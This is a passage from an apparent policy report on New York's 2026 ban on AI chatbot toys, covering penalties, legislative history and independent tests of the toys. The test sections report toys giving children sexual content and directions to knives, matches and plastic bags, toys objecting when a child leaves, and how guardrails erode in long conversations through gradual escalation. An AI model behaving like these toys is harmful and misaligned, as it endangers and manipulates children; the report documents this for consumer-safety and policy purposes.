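The AI companion law sets its penalty at $15,000 per day for "a violation". Section 1802 refers to "each violation", which helps the state somewhat because it suggests that several violations can run at the same time. The section does not specify whether violations are counted by product, by sale or by individual toy.

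Other New York laws define what counts as a violation. The yo-yo waterball ban makes each sale a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1,000. A law on social media companies, in the New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*, also sets penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day, but it lists the failures that count, such as not posting terms of service. Another article of the General Business Law treats each item and each day as a separate violation, but its penalties are only $100 for each first-time violation and no more than $1,000 in total, according to FindLaw's *Violations and penalties* (2026). The legislature has evidently been willing to count item by item when the penalties were small, which is a reason to doubt that it meant courts to do so at $15,000 per toy per day.

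These figures are also maximums, and the judge can order much less. Section 1802 doesn't list factors for choosing the amount. Past settlements suggest that the state may accept far less too. Amazon's 2015 toy-gun settlement included a civil penalty of $7,250, calculated at $50 per online sale, North Country Now reported. That implies 145 sales, and the law allowed up to $1,000 for each violation. Walmart paid proportionally more in its 2025 settlement. The total was $14,000, according to Yonkers Times' *Attorney General James Fines Walmart for Shipping Illegal Realistic Toy Guns*, or more than $1,000 for each of the nine guns it shipped. Either the state counted something besides those shipments or the two sides agreed on a figure.

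The penalties go to the state rather than to families. Penalties under the AI companion law go into a suicide prevention fund. Article 48 has no such provision, so the attorney general pays its penalties into the state treasury under the general rule in the Executive Law.

### Whether families can sue

Article 48 gives families no right to sue for a violation. A court could infer one, but that seems unlikely because the act gives enforcement to the attorney general and does not mention private claims. California's moratorium, by contrast, provides for private lawsuits.

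Parents can still sue under ordinary law if a toy injures their child or its seller lies about what it does, as they could before the ban. They would have to prove the harm or the false claim, which the attorney general does not have to do. A parent who has only found a banned toy on sale can report it to the attorney general's office but cannot make the office act.

### The start, the end and the toys already out there

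The ban starts on 22 February 2027, ninety days after Hochul signed the bill on 24 November 2026. It lasts five years and ends automatically in February 2032 unless the legislature extends it, so it covers the five holiday seasons from 2027 to 2031. Hughes's report that New York won't allow the sales "through 2031" leaves out the ban's last seven weeks or more.

The act allows officials to make any rules needed for its start before 22 February, but it doesn't name an agency to write them. These rules could settle some open questions, such as what counts as a violation, but no one is required to issue them.

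Shops get no extra time to sell their remaining stock. Holding a chatbot toy for sale becomes illegal on 22 February, even if the shop bought it months earlier. Before then, the shop can discount its stock, return it to the supplier or move it to another state. It would be safer to complete any returns or transfers before the deadline, because shipping toys from a New York warehouse afterwards might count as distribution. A shop that misses the date could take the toys off sale and set them aside for return, then argue that it no longer holds them for sale.

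The act has no exception for orders in progress when the ban begins, such as a robot paid for on 20 February and delivered on the 24th. A careful seller would therefore stop taking New York orders several days early.

Families can keep the toys they already own. The act does not order a recall or refunds, and section 1801 does not forbid companies from continuing to run a toy's chatbot or charge for a subscription. The act also does not require companies to keep the chatbots running, so if a company left the New York market and switched off its servers there, its toys would stop talking.

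While the chatbots keep running, the 2025 law on AI companions still applies to those that meet its definition. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires the operator to remind users that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The reminder can be spoken or written, but a spoken one would be better for a toy that a four-year-old is using.

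## How the bill became law and why Hochul signed it

The bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 10 March 2026 let the attorney general sue anyone who broke the ban. It also ordered four state offices to study the toys while the ban lasted. Both provisions were removed in May, before either house voted, and the law lets the attorney general sue only operators.

### From first draft to signature

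Gounardes, who represents southern Brooklyn, described his plan at an AI event in early March, while his staff were still drafting the bill. He said he had three small children and there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear or a Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it. McDonough (2026) reported that Gounardes did not yet know who would sponsor the bill in the Assembly, the legislature's other house, and that it was unclear whether Hochul would support it.

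Rebecca Kassay of Port Jefferson, Long Island, introduced the same text in the Assembly on 24 April, and three colleagues later joined her as sponsors. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *A 11144* (2026), lists two amended versions. The first came out on 8 May, while the bill was in the Committee on Science and Technology. The second followed on 14 May, a day after the bill moved to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that create penalties. By 28 May the bill was ready for a vote of the full Assembly.

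The Senate passed Gounardes's amended bill, S.9408A, on 2 June. That day the Assembly substituted it for Kassay's bill, a routine step that lets both houses vote on the same bill. The Assembly also passed it, according to the status line in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026). FastDemocracy lists no votes for Kassay's bill, presumably because the Assembly voted on the Senate's.

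The toy ban was one of several AI bills that passed in the last days of the session. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) also lists the bill on chatbot features for minors that Hochul signed in October, a bill on AI training data, and a bill that would require news organizations to disclose their use of generative AI. A broader bill on ethics and transparency for AI developers did not pass.

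Hochul signed the ban nearly six months later, on 24 November, at Grandma's Place, a book and toy shop in Harlem, according to the caption to King's report. Such a gap is normal in New York, where the legislature can wait until late in the year to send the governor a bill it passed in June.

The law's text could still change, because New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it early the next year. Hughes mentions no such agreement in his report on the signing. Any amendment in January or February would come just before the ban starts.

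### What changed between the first text and the last

The ban itself hardly changed. All three Assembly versions have the same five forbidden acts, the same definition of a chatbot toy, the same maximum penalty and the same five-year limit. The changes were in the provisions around it:

| Provision | First text (24 April) | First amended version (8 May) | Final version (14 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
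| State study | Report due within four years | None | None |
| Whom the attorney general can sue | Anyone who breaks the ban | Operators | Operators |
| When she can sue | After a violation | After a violation or when one is about to happen | After a violation or when one is about to happen |
| Severability clause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start of the ban | 60 days after the bill becomes law | 90 days | 90 days |

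In March, the enforcement clause let the attorney general sue "any person, firm, corporation", according to the New York State Senate's copy of the first bill. By 8 May, legislators had replaced it with a narrower clause. The change makes the narrower wording look less like a drafting accident, and a shop could argue in court that legislators had considered penalties for every seller and decided against them.

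The state can reasonably answer that the drafters may have copied the new clause to match the 2025 law on AI companions, or to let the attorney general act before a violation, without noticing whom it left out. Still, the history helps the shops more than it helps the state.

The removal of the severability clause probably matters less. Such a clause says that if one part of a law is invalid, the rest should stand. The New York State Senate's copy of the first amended version still includes it, but it was gone six days later. Even without one, New York courts can keep the valid part of a law if they find that the legislature would have wanted to. Also, if a court struck down the ban on selling chatbot toys, the definitions and the enforcement clause would be of little use, though the ban on making the toys in New York might survive.

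The later start gives shops another month to sell or return their stock. Even with the original 60 days, the ban would have begun on 23 January 2027, after the 2026 holiday season, because Hochul signed the bill so late.

### The study that legislators dropped

The first bill assigned the study to the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of a new digital office. They would have had to report within four years of the start of the ban, leaving the legislature about a year to act before it expired. The report would have gone to the governor, the leaders of both houses and several committee chairs, and the public could have read it online.

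The bill listed fourteen topics for the officials to study and allowed them to add others. Several were about child development, such as whether the toys have educational value, whether children become dependent on them, whether they replace human company and how their effects differ between stages of childhood. The officials also had to find out how the toys respond when a child seems to be in danger.

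Other questions were about parents and companies. Do parental controls work, and do parents use them? What do the toys record when nobody is talking to them? Do companies sell the recordings, or use them for advertising or to train AI models? Do the toys push families to buy subscriptions or virtual currency?

The list was fairly balanced for a bill that banned the product. Educational value was the first item, and officials had to report on benefits as well as risks. Many of the answers would have been useful for writing rules to replace the ban. For example, a legislator who knew that parents rarely open the control app would have good reason not to rely on parental controls.

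Some descriptions of the law still include the study, but they are out of date. Gounardes's statement on the bill's passage, on the New York State Senate's website, described a five-year moratorium during which an interagency task force "studies the potential risks". MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, a summary from June, also mentions a task force. The final version, in the New York State Senate's copy, has three sections, covering definitions, the ban and enforcement, and does not require a study.

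The study had been removed from the Assembly bill 25 days before Gounardes's statement, so his office may have reused an older description. Or he may have expected the four offices to do the work without being ordered to.

Neither Gounardes's statement nor Kassay's published comment on the signing gives a reason for the cut. It may have been made because a study on fourteen topics would take a lot of costly staff time, or because one of the four offices was so new, but these are guesses. Hochul had only proposed that office in January, as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026).

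It is odd that the bill lost its study provision, because the two sides agreed on it more than on anything else. Gounardes defended the ban as a way to give experts time to study the toys. The Toy Association, which represents toy makers, opposes moratoriums but supports study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

### What the sponsors argued

Companies were selling chatbot toys to small children before anyone had shown that the toys were safe. Gounardes's main argument was that proof of safety should come first. Kassay said more generally that consumer protections "must keep up with rapidly evolving technologies".

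In his statement on the bill's passage, he cited several kinds of harm to support this. In the most vivid example, a tester told the robot Miko that they liked jumping from high places and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested "a tree, a bench, your roof, or a window" and added a reminder to be safe.

Any parent can see what is wrong with that answer, but it is an awkward example for this law, which bans AI companions rather than dangerous advice and may not cover Miko's robot.

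The argument about attachment fits the law much better because it closely matches the definition of an AI companion. Gounardes said the toys encourage dependency because they are always available and adapt their replies to the child. He was most worried about children under five, who he said cannot yet tell an AI from a person, and about children who are isolated or have conditions such as depression, anxiety or autism.

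The statement's arguments fit the age limit less well. Gounardes called his bill a pause on toys "for small children", but it covers toys for children as old as 12. A twelve-year-old presumably knows that a talking panda is a machine. She might still become too attached to it, but that concern needs a separate argument, and the statement includes only a brief one, that such toys prepare children of any age badly for real relationships. The dropped study would have examined the stages of childhood separately.

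Gounardes also argued that the toys would replace better ways for children to spend time. He cited survey results showing that nearly two-thirds of parents worried AI toys would reduce time with friends and family, and 63% expected them to reduce other kinds of play. These figures are good evidence of parents' worry, which matters politically, but weak evidence about what children do, because a child who talks to a toy bear for half an hour might otherwise have watched television.

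The remaining arguments were about privacy and money. The toys can pick up background family conversations, and in February two US senators had pointed to a public website where anyone could download data about Miko's interactions with particular children. Gounardes was also troubled by subscriptions that limit access to a toy after a child comes to depend on it. Emotional and privacy risks seem to have persuaded other legislators too. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* gives them as the two reasons for the vote.

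He wanted to act before the market grew. His statement mentions Mattel's partnership with OpenAI and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, into seven major chatbot developers. The partnership supports his case better than the inquiry, which concerns companion chatbots in general rather than toys. A ban is easier to pass while most sellers are small and few families own the product. If a million homes had a chatbot Barbie, the legislature would be taking away something voters already owned.

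### Why Hochul signed

At the signing, Hochul talked mainly about what the toys say. She warned parents that there are "toys out there that can be harmful to your children" because they plant ideas and use explicit language. She said it was worse that children were "hearing it from a toy that you trust with your child".

That remark about trust is probably her best argument. Parents who would never leave a four-year-old alone with ChatGPT may leave her alone with a stuffed rabbit that runs on the same kind of model. A warning label might help, but only if parents read and believe it.

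Hochul named no particular test in the remarks that Hughes quoted. Her examples correspond to the findings on sex and matches in PIRG's report from earlier that month, which Hughes summarized alongside her remarks. PIRG also found that some toys acted upset when a child had to leave, which is closer to Gounardes's concern about attachment.

Hochul's reasons therefore differ somewhat from his and fit the law less well. If the main problem is explicit talk, a rule about what toys may say would address it more directly than a ban on toys that simulate a relationship. Hochul could fairly reply that, for the toys the ban covers, keeping them out of shops is more reliable because nobody can yet guarantee what a chatbot will say.

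Hochul signed the ban two days before Thanksgiving, and it starts after the holidays. For it to apply by Black Friday, 27 November, she would have had to sign it by 29 August. If she had received and signed the bill as soon as it passed in June, the ban would have started by the end of September.

Signing the bill in November could get parents' attention. Hochul signed it in a toy shop in the week of Thanksgiving, when the local news would cover it while people were choosing presents, and she used the occasion to tell them to be careful. She had to decide at about that time anyway, because the year was nearly over. Retailers learned of the ban early enough to leave the toys out of their orders for 2027.

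Electoral politics explains Hochul's interest in the subject better than it explains when she signed the toy ban. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that she had made "reining in Big Tech a key campaign platform". But she signed the ban three weeks after the November election, when it could no longer win her votes. The October law on chatbots and children did come shortly before the election. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, quoted Hochul as saying she acted then because there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped".

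In January, Hochul proposed online protections for children that did not include a toy ban. Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) summarized them as wider age checks, safer default settings on social media, parental control over children's spending and limits on certain chatbot features. But the package drew on legislation that Gounardes had sponsored, according to LI Life Politics' *Governor Introduces Children’s Online Safety Package*, so she was already working from his ideas when he proposed the ban.

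Hochul had vetoed another AI bill before she signed the toy ban, as Willard and Campbell (2026) noted in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*. The toy ban was probably one of the easier AI bills to accept because it protects small children, expires after five years, and affects a small industry whose best-known products mostly come from elsewhere.

At the signing, Hochul also said she would go further on AI regulation. It will be a key topic of her State of the State address in January, which sets out the governor's plans for the year (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). Hughes reported that the plans include placing independent experts inside AI companies. The plans are aimed at the most advanced models, so they would affect toys only indirectly.

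### Five years with no required study

Gounardes said the five years would give experts time to study the toys and legislators time to write protections based on the results. When the ban expires, the legislature would either extend it or allow the toys back, perhaps with rules. The law includes only the expiry date from this plan.

One objection is that if the evidence against the toys already justifies a ban, it is unclear why the ban should end in 2032, and if it doesn't, the state should be collecting more evidence.

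A supporter can make a fairly good case for a temporary ban. The toys may improve a great deal in five years, so a ban that suits today's products may not suit those of 2032. Meanwhile, New York's children lose little because they have plenty of other toys. On this view, the pause is worthwhile even if the state learns nothing from it, because some children will avoid harm while the technology and other governments' rules develop.

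The second half is harder to answer, though the state has people who could do the work. The offices named in the first bill can still study the toys if they choose. The legislature can hold hearings or order a faster study than the original one, whose report might not have come out until 2031. Hochul also established an AI research center in November. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, its researchers will examine whether AI systems are safe, can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Those questions are worth asking about chatbot toys, but Article 48 gives the center no role.

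The ban may make research in New York harder. If a university in Buffalo wanted to give chatbot bears to a hundred families and follow the children for a year, it might break the law, because Article 48 has no exception for research and giving the bears away might count as distributing them. The attorney general probably couldn't seek penalties from the university, which does not run the chatbot. A toy brand that supplied the bears would be at more risk, because it is an operator. The university could instead recruit families who already own the toys, but those families chose to buy them and may differ from other families in ways that distort the results.

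Some of the original questions, such as whether parents use the controls and how many pay for a subscription, can only be answered where people are buying the toys. New York would have to rely on data from other states, which someone would need to collect. That data should be good enough for most purposes, since parents in New Jersey are unlikely to behave very differently.

The law sets no safety standard that a toy maker could meet to get a toy approved before 2032. A company can either remove the features that make its chatbot an AI companion or wait for the ban to end. Any incentive to make companion toys safer will have to come from customers and regulators elsewhere.

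The expiry date puts some pressure on the legislature, because supporters of the ban have to act to keep it. Unless legislators act, the ban will end in February 2032 and the toys can go back on sale, whether or not anyone has found out how they affect children, so opponents only have to wait. Under the original plan, legislators would have received a public report about a year before the deadline, which would have been awkward to ignore.

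## What tests of the toys found

Two of the seven chatbot toys that PIRG tested for *Trouble in Toyland 2026* gave its researchers sexually explicit answers and told them where to find dangerous things around the house. PIRG published the results on 17 November 2026, a week before Hochul signed the ban.

PIRG added AI toys to its annual survey in 2025, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Its adult researchers test the toys by talking to them. They look for failures by bringing up subjects that a toy for small children should refuse to discuss and by letting some conversations run long.

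PIRG had already tested at least four of the seven toys in 2025: the Kumma bear, the Alilo bunny, Curio's Grok rocket and the Miko 3 robot. Retesting a toy is a good way to learn whether its maker fixed anything, but it also means the seven are not a random sample, so nobody can conclude that two-sevenths of the AI toys on sale would fail in the same way.

### The panda, the bunny and the toys that did better

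The GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match, Daily Voice reported. It began the explanation with a reminder about burns. The match instructions would be suitable for an adult. A model built for adults tends to answer as if an adult had asked, unless the toy maker's instructions or filters prevent it.

The Alilo bunny gave advice about sex, including bondage equipment. It also told a researcher where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags, and suggested they look for the bags together. The bunny apparently kept following its instructions to be a cheerful playmate after its topic limits had failed.

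Explaining how to light a match is worse than listing places to find knives, because most six-year-olds already know that knives are in the kitchen but may not know how to light a match. The bunny's offer to help look for plastic bags was probably more dangerous than the information it gave about them. A parent would want the toy to send the child to a grown-up instead.

Other toys may have had the same problem. PIRG wrote that some toys discussed sexual topics "while others gave instructions" on finding dangerous objects (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). The Ebloma ILY, a toy yeti, also guided users to batteries and plastic bags, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

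Kumma, the toy at the center of the 2025 scandal, did much better, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. PIRG's researchers also noted improvements in Miko 3, and parents can now switch off its chatbot completely. Their main complaints about the Curio rocket and the Ropet Kamomo concerned listening and, in Ropet's case, unexpected photographs.

Miko told Giella that PIRG's report had named it the platform with "the most consistent safety guardrails", and that its robot had beaten general-purpose AI models in the company's own child-safety tests. The PIRG finding is the better evidence because it comes from outside the company. Developers built the general-purpose models mainly for adults, so beating them is a modest achievement for a children's robot. Miko also cited its kidSAFE+ COPPA certification. COPPA is the federal law on children's online privacy, so the certification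 is weak evidence about what the robot says.

The company left out PIRG's overall advice to avoid AI-powered toys. That advice is compatible with the praise, because a robot can have the best guardrails of seven toys and still be one that PIRG wouldn't recommend for a child.

### Why long conversations weaken guardrails

The safety filters in the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. OpenAI had described the same weakness in ChatGPT a year earlier.

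As a conversation grows, the toy's standing instructions become a smaller share of the text that the model receives for each reply. If the instructions are 150 words long and each exchange between child and toy adds 60, the instructions make up about 70% of the text at the first reply and about 2% after an hour at two exchanges a minute. Developers train their models to give such instructions special weight, so their influence doesn't shrink in proportion, but far more text also affects the reply.

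The model also tends to continue patterns, including its own. If it has answered five slightly unsuitable questions, the text contains five examples of a friendly bear answering such questions, and a sixth answer fits the pattern better than a refusal. A tester can therefore reach a forbidden subject in small steps, none of them individually shocking. A filter that checks only the latest message may miss this, because "and then what do they do?" is harmless on its own.

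Training probably contributes too. If developers mostly train a model on short examples of a bad question followed by a refusal, the model gets less training in refusing after forty minutes of play.

Some of the apparent weakening could occur simply because testers ask more questions in longer conversations. If a toy has a constant 1% chance of failing each time a tester asks a forbidden question, 50 such questions give about a 40% chance of at least one failure. To tell whether guardrails really weaken, a researcher would have to ask the same question in the first minute of many conversations and in the fortieth minute of many others. PIRG's description of guardrails that broke down fits a real weakening better than bad luck. The difference matters for safety rules because limiting the length of conversations would help a great deal if guardrails weaken over time, but much less if the risk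 per question stays constant.

Toy makers can counter the weakening by repeating the standing instructions just before each reply, or by having a second model check every answer without access to the earlier conversation. They can also end a conversation that goes wrong, which removes the bad examples from the text. Kumma now cuts off inappropriate talk, which looks like this last method, though FoloToy may have combined it with others.

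Another method is to send the model no earlier turns. Miko 3 appeared to work this way in 2025. If it still does, that may be one reason its guardrails were so consistent. It is much harder for a tester or a child to get past guardrails step by step when the model can't see the previous steps.

### Kumma and the bunny a year earlier

PIRG's 2025 report covered Kumma, the Curio rocket, Miko 3 and Robot MINI, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Robot MINI could not stay connected, so the findings about conversation came from the other three.

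Kumma was the worst of the toys. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) reported that it had very few guardrails. It talked about sex at length and told researchers where to find knives and matches. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG wrote that one toy, evidently Kumma, introduced sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. This is probably the most serious finding of that year. A young child's ignorance gives some protection if a toy only answers what it is asked, but a toy that volunteers new material can expose a child who merely stumbles onto the subject.

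The same passage is fairer to the industry than most headlines were. It says that some companies had made their toys more suitable for children than the chatbots adults use, and that the guardrails varied in how well they worked.

FoloToy responded by temporarily suspending sales of all its AI toys. A year later, Kumma passed the kind of test it had failed. FoloToy may have written stricter instructions, added a filter or switched to a model that refuses more readily, but the test result alone can't show which change helped. Knowing this would be useful to other toy makers, who could copy a good filter or choose the same model.

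PIRG also tested the Alilo bunny in 2025, and it gave sexually explicit answers. It was not one of the four toys in that November's report. In December 2025 an Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process". Eleven months later the bunny failed again, and PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

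PIRG wrote that the guardrails broke down in the new tests and that the bunny "eventually" gave some explicit information, which suggests that it refused for a while first. Alilo may have improved the bunny's behavior in short conversations, which are the easiest to check, without fixing it in long ones, or it may have changed very little.

Both companies knew what PIRG had found, and each had most of a year to respond. FoloToy had a stronger reason to act because it had lost its model supplier and become the best-known example of a bad AI toy.

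### Toys that object when a child leaves

Two of the toys PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving when they said they had to go, according to FlowingData. Miko 3 was apparently one of them, since Giella reports that in 2026 it was less likely to protest at the end of a conversation than in earlier tests. The behavior had not disappeared by 2026, according to Hughes's summary of that year's findings.

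This finding got less attention than the talk about sex, but it is probably a better guide to what happens in an ordinary home. A four-year-old may never ask a toy about bondage, but every child has to stop playing at some point, for dinner or for bed, and many will tell the toy so. A researcher who says "I have to go now" is therefore testing the toy with something children normally say, without pushing it toward a failure.

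PIRG's descriptions establish that some toys discouraged people from leaving, but not how often they did so or how hard it would be for a young child to resist. "At times" and "less likely" could mean anything from one protest in three goodbyes to one in fifty. The protests could also differ in strength, from a mild "Aww, see you soon!" to proposing another game after the child has said no. A tester could easily measure the frequency by saying goodbye to each toy a hundred times, in several wordings, and reporting how often it objected.

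The cause is also uncertain. A toy maker could instruct the model to behave this way because longer play makes a subscription look worthwhile. The behavior could also be unplanned, since a model told to play a loving friend was trained on many stories in which loving friends are sad to part. Miko's improvement suggests that a maker can reduce the behavior in either case.

### The finding that 27% of answers were unsuitable

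In January 2026, Common Sense Media released an assessment of three toys: Grem, a plush toy from Curio; Bondu, from the company of the same name; and Miko 3. All three had guardrails around sensitive topics, but Common Sense Media found that 27% of their answers were not appropriate for children. Some of these answers involved self-harm or drugs, and Carley also lists sex and risky activities.

The organization rated the toys "Unacceptable". It advised parents of children under 5 to avoid such toys and urged "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13, according to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Klein got no reply from Bondu or Miko.

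The 27% figure is the share of unsuitable answers in a test, so it depends heavily on the questions and is not the chance that a toy's next sentence to a child will be unsuitable. A toy that never fails on ordinary questions, such as why the sky is blue, but fails on 54% of difficult ones would give unsuitable answers 27% of the time if testers asked equal numbers of both. If a child asked the same toy one difficult question in every hundred, about 0.5% of its answers would be unsuitable.

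The figure also depends on what counts as unsuitable. An answer that encourages self-harm and one that mentions beer at a barbecue could both fail a strict test for four-year-olds, and a single percentage gives them equal weight.

The 27% figure is still fair evidence that the toys' guardrails were unreliable at the time, because the makers had tried to block sensitive topics. Difficult questions can also be ordinary. Children ask about death and where babies come from, and some say they are sad. A toy that responds badly can do harm even if such questions are rare.

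Common Sense Media's "Unacceptable" rating for Miko 3 in January seems to contradict PIRG's finding in November that it had the most consistent guardrails. The robot's software may have changed in the ten months between them. The two groups also judged different things. PIRG compared Miko 3 with six other toys, some of them very bad, while Common Sense Media's criticisms extended to emotional attachment and subscriptions. Both results could therefore be right even if the software did not change.

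Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, cited tests that had found unsafe conversations and privacy risks. These seem to be the November tests, in which the bunny had talked about bondage and both it and the panda had talked about knives. Giella's report of the same day relies on PIRG's November report, and a day earlier Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, had called the November tests PIRG's latest. Counting each headline as a separate test would therefore overstate the evidence.

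### How often a child would hear such answers

The tests by PIRG and Common Sense Media show that particular toys can fail, but neither group set out to measure how often a child would get a harmful answer at home. Still, the maker of a toy rabbit for three-year-olds has no good excuse if the rabbit can be led into explaining bondage, even in only one conversation in a thousand.

Judging how dangerous the toys are requires knowing how often they give bad answers, and small tests are very bad at measuring rare events. Under a statistical rule of thumb, if a tester gets no bad answers in *n* tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A toy that gave no bad answers in 300 exchanges might still give one as often as once in every hundred.

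To see what this means at home, assume that a child has 50 exchanges a day with a toy, and that a tester manages two exchanges a minute:

| Rate of bad answers | Average wait before the child hears one | Clean exchanges needed to rule out a higher rate | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 days | 300 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 days | 3,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 days | 30,000 | 250 |
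| 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 years | 300,000 | 2,500 |

An afternoon of testing is therefore enough to catch a very bad toy, but far too short to show that a toy is safe. Kumma's clean result in 2026 is real progress, but its failure rate could still be high enough to trouble a parent. The calculation also overstates how much such a test shows, because it treats every exchange as independent. Exchanges in one conversation resemble each other, so 300 in a single afternoon provide less evidence than 300 spread over many conversations.

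The toy maker is in a much better position to do this testing than an outside researcher, who has to talk to the toy. The maker can send thousands of written questions straight to the model overnight. Written tests would miss failures that begin with misheard speech, so someone would still have to talk to the toy occasionally.

Adult testers probably make the toys look worse than they would in ordinary use, because they know which subjects to raise and they persist. But tests could also make the toys look better than they would in ordinary use. Small children pronounce words unclearly, change the subject without warning, and repeat a question many times because they like the answer. They may also use a toy every day for months, which gives it many more chances to fail than any tester does. A four-year-old may tell nobody about something dreadful that an adult tester would write down.

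The best evidence would come from children's real conversations with the toys, which the toy companies or their suppliers may already have. A company could have independent researchers count the unsuitable answers in a random sample. This would raise privacy problems, but the company could ask parents for consent and give the researchers transcripts with the names removed.

Test results also go out of date quickly, because the toy maker can easily swap the AI model. PIRG's report describes the panda as it was in autumn 2026. By the time the ban starts in February, the same toy might be much safer or somewhat worse.

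### Whether anyone has been hurt

The tests recorded the toys' answers, and no child took part in them. None of the published findings described here links a burn, a cut or a poisoning to something a chatbot toy said.

General statistics on toy injuries cover toys of every kind, so they do not isolate the effect of chatbot toys. US emergency rooms treated fewer toy-related injuries in 2020 and 2021, and the number rose again afterwards, according to NYPIRG's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025), a copy of PIRG's report for that year. The increase began before chatbot toys were common, and part of it may only reflect families returning to hospitals after the worst of the COVID pandemic.

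Injury records would also probably miss injuries caused by what a toy said. If a toy panda explained matches to a boy and he burned his hand, the hospital would record a burn from a match. It would learn about the toy only if a nurse asked where he got the idea and he remembered. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a toy with a sharp edge, where the cause of an injury is obvious.

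The lack of reported injuries is still some evidence that dangerous advice from the toys has not hurt many children. If it had, at least a few parents would presumably have found out and told a reporter, given how much coverage the subject got in two holiday seasons. The most reasonable guess is that physical injuries have been rare so far, partly because few families own the toys. Harm from sexual talk would come from the conversation itself, so it would not show up in emergency rooms.

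### Whether Kumma's improvement argues for a safety standard

The Kumma bear went from the worst toy in one year's tests to one of the better ones in the next, while New York had no ban in force. A critic of the ban could reasonably say that the state should have required every toy to do what Kumma now does, and that the problem can't be hopeless if a small company could fix its bear within a year.

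Alilo faced the same testers and promised a review, but it still sold a toy bunny that failed. Publicity also affects only the products that somebody tests, and PIRG tested seven toys when dozens were on sale. This is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but a weak one against a legally binding standard, which could have kept the bunny off the shelves until it passed.

Writing a standard that works would be harder than repeating PIRG's tests. A company that knows the questions in advance can block those subjects and change nothing else, and companies can already learn a good deal about what to block from PIRG's published findings. Testers would need to keep some questions secret, hold long conversations as well as short ones, and repeat the tests whenever the maker changed the model. They would also have to count needless refusals, because otherwise a toy that refused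 every question would rank as the safest.

A state government or a testing laboratory could do all of this, but someone would have to set an acceptable failure rate, and it is hard to imagine a legislator defending a rate of one sexual answer in 100,000. Toy safety rules normally avoid this problem because a small part either comes off a toy in a pull test or stays on.

Kumma's improvement favors a standard over a ban if the aim is to stop explicit talk, Hochul's main concern. It shows very little about dependency, which worried Gounardes more. A lonely child may become just as attached to a bear that refuses to discuss sex or matches, and perhaps more so, because the parents will have less reason to take it away.

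## Effects on young children and on their privacy

A chatbot toy might change how a small child plays and whom she goes to when she is upset, even if it never gave an unsuitable answer. It would also send her voice to a company's servers. Researchers have barely begun to study the effects on children's behavior. The privacy risks are better documented, partly because two toy companies left records of their toys' conversations with children where strangers could get them.

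### From talking object to friend

Children give names and feelings to silent toys too, but they make up the toy's half of the conversation and decide what it wants. A chatbot toy responds to what a child just said and may tell her that it is her friend, which gives her much better reason to think that it has thoughts and feelings. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), a warning to holiday shoppers, describes the technology as designed to "communicate like a trusted friend".

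Making up a doll's side of a conversation may be good practice for understanding other people. A randomized trial, *Doll play improves false belief reasoning*, compared playing with dolls to playing on a tablet. The children who played with dolls got better at understanding that another person can believe something untrue. In laboratory sessions before the trial's main play period, children also talked roughly twice as much about what others think and feel when they had dolls as when they had tablets. The trial did not include chatbot toys, and a child might well talk about feelings with one. But if the benefit comes from inventing the doll's thoughts, a toy that supplies them could help less.

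Other children are also more difficult companions than chatbots, because they want a turn, get bored and go home. Four-year-olds learn to share and negotiate by dealing with them. Common Sense Media worries that an "always-available, always-agreeable" companion will make real relationships seem hard by comparison. Rachel Franz, who directs a program at Fairplay, says in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that the toys may displace time with people and play that uses all the senses. Ten minutes with an AI toy before dinner probably displaces very little, but an hour a day, which is about what some brands allow before they charge, could displace a good deal.

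Attachment could then make it hard for the child to stop playing, especially if the toy protests when she says goodbye, as some toys did in PIRG's tests. A child who believes the toy has feelings hears "Don't go yet" as a request from a friend, and may feel that leaving is unkind. An adult would find the same words from a phone app easier to ignore.

### Three- to five-year-olds with Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy robot from Curio, at children's centers in London. The children were 3 to 5 years old, according to Sim in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to aid conversation. The study focused on areas with high levels of social and economic disadvantage. The researchers also surveyed early-years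 educators and held focus groups and workshops with educators and 19 leaders of children's charities.

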